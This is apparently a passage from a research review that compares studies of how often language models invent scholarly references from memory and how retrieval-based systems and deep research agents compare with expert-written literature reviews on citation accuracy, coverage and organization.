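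The definition of a real reference matters at least as much. In the main results, Naser counts a reference as real if its match score is 80 or more. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the share of references counted as invented from 42% to 17% across all ten models, and from 57% to 23% for the worst model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.5 also drops from sixth place to last. The lower threshold is probably a better test of whether a reference exists, because a model with web search confirmed 71 of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79. Most of the references counted as invented in the main results were therefore real works cited with faulty details.

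Naser's overall rate of invented references is 42%, but both kinds of request from memory gave rates of 55% or more. The totals must therefore also include references from another part of the study, in which the models chose five papers from a supplied list. As a result, the published range, from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, probably understates how often these models invent references from memory, at least at the stricter threshold.

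Topaz and colleagues count how many references are right in every detail they check. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier about equally often, in 78% and 77% of responses. But Opus listed the authors correctly for 79% of these papers and Sonnet for only 29%. As a result, 55% of all Opus responses were correct in every field, compared with 20% for Sonnet. No other model did better than Opus. Across all 26 models, the journal was right in 97% of the verifiable references and the year in 96%, but the author list in only 52%. The usual error was a correct first author followed by invented coauthors. This fits the idea that a model can't infer arbitrary details, and a test that checks only titles will miss many of these errors.

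Differences between fields can be as large as differences between models. In the test by Xu and colleagues, models invented an average of 29% of references for research on language processing and 80% for digital libraries. The prompts named an example paper for each field, which may have affected these numbers. Grok 4 Fast, for instance, produced no valid references in artificial intelligence, mostly because it made up titles from pieces of the examples. Naser found rates of 27% for language processing and AI and 50% for structural engineering, a field that publishes mainly in subscription journals.

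The choice of database affects the count because no index is complete. Tang and colleagues relied on Semantic Scholar alone, and their program agreed with human judges on 86 of 100 references. Xu and colleagues searched two academic databases and then the open web. They checked 400 references that their program had rejected and found that 392 of the rejections were correct.

Finally, some prompts do not allow a model to decline. Xu and colleagues required an exact number of references and forbade an empty answer. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but still required at least eight. GPT-5-mini, which invented references at the lowest rate in that study, also supplied the second-fewest references, 3,555 compared with 8,952 for Llama 4 Scout.

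The ranking of models can depend on whether declined requests are counted. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention in the biomedical test, inventing references in 10.2% of its responses, but it declined to answer in 52.1% of cases. Among the references it did supply, 21.3% were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and had a rate of 13.0%. Someone worried about false references entering a manuscript might still prefer Opus 4.8, but Sonnet 4.5 would give more real references to someone who needs them.

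The models gave no references in 3,030 answers to prompts that told them not to cite papers. Naser also claims, based on this result, that asking for references causes models to invent them, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction.

### Size, fame and repetition

If limited capacity is to blame for invented references, larger models should remember more papers. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested this by asking 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. They scored every reference from 0 to 1 for the accuracy of its details and its relevance. For 16 open models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), the scores roughly follow the formula

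score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The table gives the scores that the formula predicts for two model sizes.

| Works on the topic | 40 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
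| 100 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

The formula explains about 60% of the variation in the scores. By this formula, making a model ten times larger helps about as much as having 1,600 times as many papers on the topic. Smith and colleagues did not have access to the training data, so S is only a stand-in for how often the data mention a topic.

The extra papers that larger models recall are less famous. The references that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations with 8 billion parameters and 806 with 405 billion. Limited capacity would explain why recall extends gradually to lesser-known work as models grow, though larger models may also have had better training data.

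Obscure topics remained hard for the largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the school dropout topic. For a review of a small field, searching for sources is clearly cheaper than building a model that large.

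Real references also tend to recur when someone repeats a request, while invented ones tend to change. Xu and colleagues measured how often titles recurred across runs, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for real references and 0.04 for invented ones. In Naser's data, 89% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three runs were real, compared with 29% of those it gave only once. Those figures may be too favorable if they include choices from supplied lists, because a model that picks from the same real papers each time will repeat itself. Both results still suggest that asking several times and discarding references that do not recur would remove many invented references, but it would also favor famous papers even more strongly.

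### Models from 2026

Newer models tend to invent fewer references. In the biomedical test, the five models from 2026 invented a reference in 35% of responses, compared with 55% for all 26 models, and got every field right in 32%, compared with 15%. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gave a real paper with a working identifier in 76% of its responses and got every field right in 48%.

The same model did somewhat better on an easier task. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave it the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers from leading journals and asked for 20 relevant references for each paper. They ran every request at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Their program confirmed 78.3% of the references at low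 effort and 84.8% at high effort. It found no acceptable match for 12.4% at low effort and 6.8% at high effort, and only possible matches for the rest. The confirmed share at low effort ranged from 53% to 86% across fields.

Extra reasoning cannot add a paper to the model's memory, so the improvement must come from better use of what the model already remembers. The model may be rejecting references it is unsure of or, as Mobini and colleagues suggest, shifting toward better-known papers. Summaries of its reasoning mentioned checking authors and titles more often at high effort. Within each effort setting, though, references were no more reliable when the summary mentioned more checking.

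No closed-book test of scholarly references appears to cover any model released after May 2026, so how often the best current systems invent references is unknown. The closest evidence is from law, where *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai statutes without a search tool. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 sections it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the sections it cited, while GLM 5.3 Flash, a weaker model, invented 14.9%.

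Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Terra did far better here than any model did with research papers, but the task is easier. A country has a limited number of statutes, legal texts mention them constantly, and their sections normally run in numerical order, so a model that remembers the wrong section of a real law will often still name one that exists. A reference to a paper with a wrong page number or coauthor doesn't match any real paper.

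### Models that normally search

Many current models are trained to use search tools, and taking these away in a closed-book test may itself change how the models cite. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer versions of four open models on mathematical questions without internet access. The newer versions cited far more. The share of references that were invented rose for two models, stayed level for one and fell for one, but the number of invented references per answer rose for all four. One possible explanation is that the models learned to cite routinely while training with search tools and still do so without them. DeepSeek V4 Pro invented 20% of its references, up from 10% for its predecessor, although it had the best recall of all 38 models in the study by Smith and colleagues.

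A closed-book rate therefore can't be applied to a product that searches, and it may not match the same model's rate in a product that only allows searching. In *NitiBench+*, the rate of invented statutes when a search tool was available depended on whether the model used it. Xu and colleagues ran half of their requests with online search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, and the average share of invented references was slightly higher with these options on (55%) than off (53%). For GPT-5 it rose from 43% to 59%. They had set both options through an outside service, which may not have activated the developers' own search tools, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of retrieval. For the same reason, a setting labeled "search" is not evidence that a model looked up its references.

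## Experiments that give the same model sources or withhold them

Closed-book tests measure how often a model invents references, but not how access to sources would change its output. To measure that, researchers compare the same model's output on the same requests with and without retrieval. The comparison is rarely completely fair, because text written from memory comes with no passages to check it against, and the version with retrieval often gets more drafts and computing time.

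### GPT-4o alone, with passages and in a full pipeline

Asai and colleagues made one of the most detailed comparisons when they built OpenScholar, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature* in 2026. They tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in three conditions:

- Alone, the model answered from memory and listed the titles of the papers it referred to.
- With plain retrieval, it also received ten passages from an earlier version of OpenScholar's paper collection.
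- In the full pipeline, the system added a wider search, reranking, self-criticism and a final citation check.

The main test had 100 computer science questions that each required several papers to answer. For each question, two experts searched the web and listed the ingredients of a good answer, with an average of 4.4 ingredients per question. A language model then graded the answers. The ingredients counted for 60% of the "correctness" score, and general criteria such as length, expertise, citations and quoted excerpts counted for 40%. Citation F1 combines citation recall (R) and citation precision (P) as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are high.

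| Condition | Correctness | Citation F1 | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 | $0.006 |
| GPT-4o with plain retrieval | 52.4 | 31.1 | $0.01 |
| GPT-4o in the full pipeline | 57.7 | 39.5 | $0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 44.9 | 0.0 | $0.0004 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with plain retrieval | 48.5 | 24.5 | $0.0004 |
| Llama 3.1 70B in the full pipeline | 52.5 | 45.9 | $0.01 |

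Plain retrieval raised GPT-4o's correctness by 7.4 points, but some of that gain may not reflect better content. An answer with invented references presumably loses points on the general criteria even if it contains every ingredient the experts listed. The test favors memory in one respect, though, because the experts often wanted background information, which Asai and colleagues found language models are good at supplying.

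Newer papers probably don't explain the gain, because the collection used in these tests ended in January 2023, more than a year before this version of GPT-4o came out.

The full pipeline added another 5.3 points, but it cost about eight times as much as the model alone, so the improvement could come from extra computation rather than better sources. Removing one step at a time gives a partial answer:

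| GPT-4o pipeline | Correctness | Citation F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| Without reranking | 52.4 | 22.9 |
| Without self-criticism | 55.1 | 31.0 |
| Without the final citation check | 55.6 | 30.6 |

Choosing better passages affected correctness about twice as much as either step that reworks the draft. Asai and colleagues did not have GPT-4o criticize and revise its answers without sources, so it is unclear how much revision alone would help.

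Adding more passages can also make results worse. An 8-billion-parameter Llama without special training scored higher on correctness with ten passages than with five. Beyond ten, its correctness and citation quality both declined, and citation F1 fell as low as 10.

Retrieval lowered GPT-4o's score on QASA, a set of detailed questions about individual papers on AI. The system had to find the right paper in the whole collection. GPT-4o scored 21.2 alone, 18.3 with plain retrieval and 18.7 in the full pipeline. On the same questions, plain retrieval raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 13.7 to 22.7.

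The score for QASA is ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. GPT-4o's lower score could mean worse answers or just different wording. The retriever may also have found passages from the wrong papers, which would hurt a model that already knew the answer more than one that did not. Plain retrieval raised GPT-4o's accuracy on yes-or-no biomedical questions, where wording doesn't matter, from 65.8% to 75.1% in one test and from 77.8% to 79.3% in another.

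### Why citation scores from memory are close to zero

GPT-4o's citation F1 of 0.1 is low partly because of how Asai and colleagues scored answers written from memory. They looked up each title the model listed and, if the paper existed, used its abstract as the cited text.

In computer science, GPT-4o listed an average of 5.7 papers per answer, of which 4.5 did not exist. Even if every real paper had supported the sentence that cited it, citation precision could not have exceeded about 21%. In biomedicine, 95% of the listed papers did not exist, so precision could not have exceeded about 5%.

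The test was then harder for real papers cited from memory than for retrieved ones. A paper may well report a finding in its results section but not in its abstract, in which case the citation would fail. With retrieval, the checker used the passages the model had when it wrote. Retrieved papers were also sure to exist, because the model could cite only what the system had found.

The rise from 0.1 to 31.1 therefore reflects fewer invented papers, a better match between papers and claims, and a more lenient check. A fairer test would compare claims with the full text of the cited papers in both conditions. Retrieval would still score much higher, since most of GPT-4o's references from memory would fail that test too.

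Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, faced the same problem with medical questions and left the citation scores blank for answers written from memory. Two small open models gave references that were wrong, invented or badly formatted, and some of the real papers were behind paywalls. GPT-4o formatted its references well, but all of them dated from before 2018. A blank is arguably more informative than a zero here, because a zero would suggest that someone had checked the claims against the papers and found no support.

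### What scientists preferred

Asai and colleagues also had 16 scientists compare the systems' answers with answers written by experts. The experts were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who spent an average of 56 minutes on each of 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine. They could use ordinary search engines but no language models, and nobody judged answers to their own questions.

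In the table, the last two columns give the difference between the system's score and the expert's on a five-point scale.

| System | System preferred | Tie | Expert preferred | Coverage | Organization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| GPT-4o in the full pipeline | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| OpenScholar's own 8-billion-parameter model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | +0.7 | −0.3 |

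GPT-4o's text was already better organized than the experts' when it wrote from memory. The pipeline mainly helped it cover more, which may be why the scientists came to prefer its text. A small model trained for the task and given papers also did better against the experts than GPT-4o did from memory.

These preferences are weak evidence of whether the citations were sound. The scientists spent about five minutes on each comparison, which left hardly any time to open the cited papers. In a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% gave coverage as a main reason for the choice and only 9% mentioned citations.

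Length could have influenced the judgments too. In the published study, answers from the two OpenScholar versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words, compared with 424 for the experts, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. Asai and colleagues tested this by taking the GPT-4o pipeline's answers to 50 of the questions and shortening them to about 333 words. The scientists preferred the short answers or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers. Length therefore does not explain why the pipeline beat the experts. GPT-4o alone was not tested this way, so length may still explain part of the difference between GPT-4o with and without sources.

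### References and key points in complete reviews

OpenScholar's answers are much shorter than a published review. *SurveyGen* (Bao, Nayeem and colleagues, 2025) tested complete reviews by having six models write on the topics of 120 highly cited reviews from biology, medicine, psychology and computer science. In the first condition, a model received only the topic, wrote an outline and then filled in the sections.

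| Model, from memory | References that exist | Expert's references cited | Expert's key points made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.8% | 5.8% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.6% | 4.1% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.2% | 3.6% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 3.7% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.4% | 2.7% | 44.4% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 9.3% | 3.3% | 41.7% |

The share of references that exist is probably somewhat too low, because a title had to match a database record exactly. Even so, the contrast between the columns is large. Claude invented or garbled well over half of its references, yet it made nearly half of the expert's main points.

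This fits the distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts, although key-point recall also ignores whether a real source stands behind a point.

Bao and colleagues then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet three kinds of help. In plain retrieval, it received the papers whose abstracts were most similar to the topic. An improved version added papers cited by several of the retrieved ones and ranked all candidates by relevance, academic standing and variety. In the third, Claude received the expert's own outline and references.

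| What Claude received | Its references that the expert also cited | Expert's references cited | Expert's key points made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic only | 11.8% | 5.8% | 46.6% |
| Papers from plain retrieval | 5.2% | 6.9% | 42.2% |
| Papers from improved retrieval | 15.9% | 17.7% | 50.3% |
| Expert's outline and references | supplied | supplied | 54.7% |

With plain retrieval, all the papers were real, but Claude made fewer of the expert's points than it had from memory. Roughly a third of the real references Claude recalled were also on the expert's list, compared with one in twenty of the retrieved papers. Similarity to a topic is a poor guide to a paper's importance. A review of deep learning should cite the 1986 paper on backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, but a search for "deep learning" may rank it low because its abstract doesn't use the term.

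The improved version did better on every measure, although the test favors it somewhat. This version ranks papers partly by citation counts, and highly cited reviews probably tend to cite well-known work.

Even with the expert's own references and outline, Claude covered only 8 percentage points more of the key points than it did from memory. Across the six models, the gain ranged from 5 percentage points for GLM-4-Flash to 11 for GPT-4.1. The models received only abstracts, so full papers might have helped more.

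Some of the 120 reviews were probably in the models' training data. Bao and colleagues argue that this hardly affects the comparison because all conditions share the problem. But a model without sources depends entirely on its training, so having seen the expert's review should help most in that condition. Retrieval may therefore help more on a topic that nobody has reviewed yet than it did in this experiment.

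### Plain models and deep research agents

A system with search can have the opposite advantage, because it may find the review it is being compared with. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *SurveyLens*, which compared 11 systems on 100 topics from ten disciplines. They tested two plain models, the same vendors' deep research agents, and seven systems built to write reviews. A language model graded each part of the reviews from 1 to 5.

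| System | Outline | Content | Length compared with the human review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.03 | 4.30 | 21% |
| Qwen Deep Research | 2.78 | 4.30 | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.30 | 3.73 | 9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 4.24 | 4.31 | 32% |

References showed the clearest difference between the groups. Plain models averaged 1.24, the specialized systems 2.24, the agents 2.43 and the human reviews 3.13.

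The two Qwen systems make the better comparison, since their reviews were about equally long. The agent's reference score was 2.36 and the plain model's was 1.06, but their content scores were identical. Gemini's agent scored higher than the plain model on content as well, but it wrote more than three times as much, so search may not be the reason.

The specialized systems all ran on a Qwen model much smaller than Qwen3-Max. They all still beat both plain models on references, but none matched Qwen3-Max on content. For references, a larger model apparently does not make up for missing sources.

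The content scores are weak evidence, however. When Guo and colleagues compared the grader's judgments with those of seven computer scientists, the grader and the scientists agreed on which of two systems had better content only 50.6% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They agreed 70% of the time on references and 81% on outlines.

In the check for copied reviews, 86% of the texts from Gemini's agent drew substantially on the human review of the same topic, compared with 8% for Qwen's agent and 1% for the plain models. Removing these texts changed the agents' average scores by only 0.02 points, but left just 14 reviews from Gemini's agent. Finding an existing review is helpful in ordinary use, but in a test it makes it hard to tell whether the agent can synthesize a literature that nobody has summarized.

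### Searching before or after writing

Retrieval can inform what a model writes or supply citations for text it has already written. *MedCite* separates these two uses. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o biomedical questions from the BioASQ and PubMedQA collections and searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, at different stages.

| When the system searched | BioASQ: correct answers | BioASQ: citation recall | PubMedQA: correct answers | PubMedQA: citation recall |
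| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After writing | 87.7% | 79.6% | 50.6% | 75.9% |
| Before writing | 92.6% | 53.9% | 75.6% | 51.3% |
| Before and after | 92.6% | 84.9% | 75.6% | 84.5% |

Models gave better answers when they searched before answering, but their citations were better when they answered from memory and then searched for sources. On PubMedQA, GPT-4o answered only about half of the questions correctly from memory, but the citations added later fully supported 76% of its statements. A reader could therefore check the citations, find most of them sound, and still come away with the wrong answer.

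Wang and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with Llama 3 8B when they attached citations the same way in every condition. Retrieving sources before writing raised the share of correct answers from 71.4% to 82.9% but lowered citation recall from 59.1% to 49.0%. As they point out, a source can support a statement that is wrong or irrelevant to the question. When writing from memory, models may also produce more general sentences, which a large database is likely to support in some way.

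In the 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, by contrast, citations added after the text was written were much worse than those produced while writing from retrieved passages. One likely reason is that *MedCite* searches PubMed anew for every statement and has a language model choose among the results. Text written from memory can get high support scores if the search is good, so support is a poor indicator of where the text came from.

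### Criticism of earlier work

Search does not seem to make models more critical of the papers they cite. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed sentences with citations from 1,746 conference papers on language processing and asked six models to fill the gaps. They gave each model the paper's title, the section heading, the sentences before and after the gap, and the number of works to cite. Another model then classified each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or just mentioning it.

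Human authors contrasted their work with the cited paper, or disagreed with it, in 19% of cases, compared with 11% to 17% for the models. When the original sentence was contrasting, the models kept the contrast only 35% to 51% of the time and wrote a supporting sentence instead 12% to 31% of the time. A second model used as a judge found even fewer contrasting sentences. All the papers appeared after the models' training ended, so the models could not have memorized the originals.

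Giving GPT-5.1 live web search left this tendency essentially unchanged. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that it arises when the model writes, not from a lack of sources. That is plausible, but they tested search with only one of the six models. The task also puts models at a disadvantage, because "contrasting" includes citing a method that the citing paper improves on, and the model is given only two neighboring sentences, which may not mention the improvement.

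In *SurveyGen*'s small human evaluation, retrieval also made little difference to critical analysis. Three doctoral students compared generated reviews with expert ones, using five computer science reviews per condition. They rated the generated review's critical analysis at least as good as the expert's in 8 of 15 comparisons when the model wrote from memory and in 9 of 15 when it used improved retrieval.

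## Comparisons of grounded systems with expert reviews

Retrieval removes most invented references, but a grounded review can still omit much of what an expert's review of the same topic covers. Some researchers distinguish failures to find papers from failures to use them by giving a system the expert's references.

### Papers found and papers used

A system that cites only retrieved papers cannot cite a larger share of the expert's references than it has found. The share it cites is

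reference recall = share of the expert's references retrieved × share of those that the writer cites

In *SurGE*, Su, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 205 computer science reviews, which cite 66 papers on average, and a search collection of about 1.1 million papers. They trained a retriever on four fifths of the reviews. The retriever fetched 100 papers for each test topic, and six systems wrote reviews from those papers.

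The 100 papers included 36.7% of the expert's references, or about 24 of 66. The best system, SurveyForge, cited 8.7%, or about 6, which is roughly a quarter of the expert's references it had received (0.367 × 0.24 ≈ 0.087). The table shows what the formula gives if only one stage improves.

| Retrieval | Writing | Expert's references cited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finds 37% | Uses 24% of those | 9% |
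| Finds 37% | Uses half of those | 18% |
| Finds all | Uses 24% of those | 24% |
| Finds 37% | Uses all of those | 37% |

Su and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is selecting and synthesizing papers, because the retriever's top 1,000 results contain 68% of the expert's references but no system cites even 10%. However, the systems received only 100 papers, so they could cite at most 37% of the expert's references. Almost two thirds of the references were lost in retrieval, and the systems left out three quarters of the rest. Giving them more papers would let them cite more of the expert's references but would also make selection harder, because going from 100 papers to 1,000 adds about 21 of those references and almost 880 other papers.

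### What deep research agents find

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests finding papers separately from organizing them. It uses 72 highly cited reviews about large language models, each with a diagram that sorts the literature into categories and subcategories. The reviews cite 3,815 papers in total, an average of 53 each.

In November and December 2025, seven deep research agents were given the titles of the reviews and asked for relevant papers, arranged by topic. OpenAI's agent, built on o3, found 20.9% of the expert's papers, though its average over three runs was 17.8%. The other six found between 3% and 15%.

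The finding that the agents performed poorly overall is more reliable than their ranking, because their instructions differed. Three agents could list only papers available on the preprint server arXiv, and Gemini's prompt mistakenly described every topic as the alignment of language models.

Zhang and colleagues later ran three newer models with web search. They gave the models a neutral description of the topic instead of the review's title and told them not to copy existing reviews.

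| Agent | Expert's papers found | Listed papers that the expert cited | Papers listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 (2025) | 20.9% | 29.3% | 35 |
| Qwen (2025) | 4.4% | 7.8% | 43 |
| Kimi-K3 (retest) | 20.9% | 18.7% | 66 |
| GPT-5.6-sol (retest) | 23.8% | 13.7% | 94 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (retest) | 25.1% | 8.0% | 171 |

The newer models found slightly more of the papers in the expert's review, mainly because they listed more papers. Qwen3.8-Max listed 136 more papers per topic than o3 had, and found about two more of the expert's. The gain may be small partly because the retest was harder, since a description gives a search engine less to match than the exact title.

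Some agents found the expert's review and could have copied its references. In the original test, Qwen's agent found the review most often but retrieved only 4.4% of the papers the expert cited, so copying does not seem to have inflated the best scores.

### Organizing the expert's papers

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues gave eight models the titles and abstracts of all the papers in each expert's diagram and asked for a hierarchy of categories. They compared the model's categories with the expert's using the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often the two agree about whether a pair of papers belongs in the same category. Random grouping scores 0% on average and perfect agreement scores 100%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 34.9%.

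People also disagree about how to group papers, so a low agreement score does not show that a grouping is bad. When two graduate students independently organized the papers from ten of the reviews, their agreement with each other was 22.9%. The models' average agreement with the expert on the same ten reviews was 35.8%.

The shape of the hierarchy gives clearer evidence. The experts' hierarchies had 4.9 levels on average and the students' had 4.7, while the models' averages ranged from 3.0 to 4.0 over 70 runs. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 how many levels to build, it built that many, but its agreement with the expert fell from 29.0% to 14.7%. It had added levels without finding meaningful divisions, and two thirds of its lowest-level categories held a single paper, compared with 17% of the expert's.

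The students also scored higher than every model on a measure that compares the chain of headings above each paper with the expert's chain. After an adjustment for depth, they still led the model whose groupings were closest to the experts' by 13 percentage points. But this measure depends mostly on the wording of the headings. Placing papers at random under the expert's own headings scored 77%, far above any model.

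### Related-work sections from recent papers

Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) built *DeepScholar-Bench* from new papers to avoid reviews that models may have seen in training, and designed it so that they could add more papers every month. Each system receives a paper's abstract and writes the paper's related-work section, which places it among earlier studies. The main test uses 63 computer science papers from April to June 2025, whose related-work sections cite 23 works on average. Every system could search only arXiv, and only for papers that came out before the one in question.

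A language model extracts the essential facts from the human-written section and labels each of the section's references as important or replaceable. Fact coverage is the share of those facts that also appear in the system's text, and reference coverage is the share of the important references that the system cites. To measure support, Patel and colleagues count a citation as precise if the source backs at least one claim in the sentence. They count a sentence as fully supported if all of its claims are backed by the combination of its own citations, those in the neighboring sentences and the abstract in the prompt. This test for full support is more lenient than the usual citation recall.

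| System | Fact coverage | Reference coverage | Citation precision | Fully supported sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 39.2% | 18.7% | 39.9% | 13.8% |
| o3 with a search tool | 34.8% | 16.5% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with a search tool | 30.7% | 13.1% | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| DeepScholar-ref (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 33.1% | 18.1% | 90.4% | 93.7% |

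No system in the main test reached 40% on either kind of coverage. OpenAI's agent covered the most, but few of its sentences had full support. DeepScholar-ref, a pipeline that Patel and colleagues built themselves, cited almost as many important references, and its sentences were far better supported.

Patel and colleagues repeated the test on 200 papers from November 2025 that also covered physics, biology, economics and finance. They ran only four systems, and reference coverage was again low.

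### Supplying the expert's references

To test writing separately from finding sources, Patel and colleagues gave DeepScholar-ref the important references from the human-written section. They ran the system on GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and they also tried two commercial web search services.

| Source of papers | Reference coverage | Fact coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv search | 15.2% | 30.7% |
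| Tavily web search | 7.0% | 32.7% |
| Parallel web search | 16.0% | 44.4% |
| Important references supplied | 100% | 52.8% |

Even with all the important references, the system left out almost half of the essential facts, much as Claude did with the expert's references in *SurveyGen*, so better search would close only part of the gap.

A system given the right references can still cite them for the wrong claims. In *LiRA*, Go, Ly and colleagues (2025) gave the references of published reviews to four systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Their own system, also called LiRA, divides the work among a planner, writers, an editor and a reviewer that can send a draft back up to three times. It had the best citations of the four, with a combined precision and recall score of 0.76 on computer science reviews and 0.73 on reviews from 23 subject areas. Go and colleagues removed invented titles before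 scoring, so the remaining errors are mostly real papers matched to claims they don't support.

### Pipeline design and citation quality

Systems that retrieve sources can still differ widely in how well they cite. In *SurGE*, four systems used the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, and started from the same 100 papers per topic.

| System | Expert's references cited | Citation score by sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
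| Plain retrieval | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| AutoSurvey | 3.5% | 48.7% |
| StepSurvey | 6.3% | 46.4% |
| SurveyForge | 8.7% | 47.7% |

The plain retrieval system summarizes the papers in batches and merges the summaries. The other three systems plan an outline, choose papers for each section and write the sections separately, which nearly doubled the citation score. A stronger model also helped. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the plain retrieval system cited 7.8% of the expert's references and scored 41.2%.

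These citation scores are all poor. A citation gets one point if the paper's abstract supports the sentence, half a point if the abstract neither supports nor contradicts it, and zero if the abstract contradicts it or the paper is not in the collection. A review whose citations were all in the collection but neutral would score 50%, more than any of these systems. Plain retrieval scored 25%, so at least half of its citations must have got zero.

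AutoSurvey (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an early example of such a pipeline, drafts an outline from the abstracts of 1,200 papers, retrieves 60 papers for each subsection, and then revises the text and checks its citations. The paper compares it with plain retrieval on 20 topics, using Claude 3 Haiku and the same number of papers for both. In reviews of 8,000 tokens, citation recall was 82% for AutoSurvey and 78% for plain retrieval. At 64,000 tokens, AutoSurvey still scored 82%, but plain retrieval fell to 69%. Searching again for each subsection probably matters more as a review gets longer and covers more subjects.

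Without retrieval, AutoSurvey's citation recall was 60%, whereas GPT-4o's citation scores were close to zero when it wrote from memory in the OpenScholar experiments. AutoSurvey matches each reference in a draft to a paper in its collection, which may have turned some invented references into real, relevant ones.

Wang and colleagues also examined 100 claims that the cited papers did not support. Fifty-one claims went further than the cited paper did. For example, one draft said that a technique could benefit from advances in another area, but the paper it cited about that area never discussed the connection. Another 39 claims cited an unsuitable paper, and only 10 misstated what a relevant paper said.

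In *SURVEYX*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured which steps of their pipeline affect citations. The pipeline runs on GPT-4o. It extracts key points from each paper, writes from them, and then compares each paragraph with the key points again to remove irrelevant citations and add better ones.

| Version of SurveyX | Citation recall | Citation precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 85.2% | 78.1% |
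| Simpler outline step | 85.1% | 77.1% |
| Search with the initial keywords only | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Full texts instead of key points | 60.1% | 56.5% |
| No final comparison with the sources | 55.4% | 55.0% |

The final comparison made the largest difference, which suggests that many citations in the first draft were wrong or missing. These tests within one system are more informative than the reported lead over AutoSurvey, because the AutoSurvey scores that Liang and colleagues list are identical to those published in 2024, when AutoSurvey ran on a different model.

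### Abstracts and full text

Many of these systems read only abstracts. The *SurGE* collection contains only titles, abstracts, and other catalog data, and AutoSurvey reads at most the first 1,500 tokens of a paper. Abstracts may omit details that a critical review needs, such as the sample size.

Supplying full texts without first extracting their key points may not help. In SurveyX, replacing the key points with full texts lowered citation recall by 25 percentage points. Relevant passages are harder to find in a long input, and fewer papers fit when each is included in full. Extracting key points from the full text keeps some of the detail without the length. Liang and colleagues did not test SurveyX with only abstracts, so it is unclear how much the full texts contributed.

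In *TaxoBench*, adding summaries of the papers to their abstracts also did not improve the models' groupings. Agreement with the expert fell from 31.2% to 28.4% for Qwen3-Max and barely changed for GPT-5. The two students disagreed so much that this drop is only weak evidence that the groupings got worse.

*STRUCTSURVEY* (Pedinotti and Santus, 2026) used only abstracts because processing thousands of full papers would have cost too much. Its system extracts methods, data sets and tasks from the abstracts and records how they are related. Language models rated its reviews higher for structure, depth and synthesis than those of a similar system without this step. They did not rate its critical analysis higher, possibly because authors rarely describe a study's weaknesses in the abstract.

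### Whether an expert's list is a fair standard

An expert's reference list is one selection among many. If five papers report the same finding and the expert cites two, a system that cites the other three gets no credit. Su and colleagues reply that their reviews are peer-reviewed and highly cited, so the lists are the best available stand-in for what researchers in a field consider its core literature. Patel and colleagues partly accept the objection, since they count only the references that they consider hard to replace. But the language model that labeled the references missed about half of those that doctoral students called important.

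A second expert's list for the same topic would show how much experts normally disagree. Zhang and colleagues compared experts this way on organizing papers, but not on finding them. Without a second list, a recall of 21% shows that a system chose very different papers from the expert, but not how much worse its choice was.

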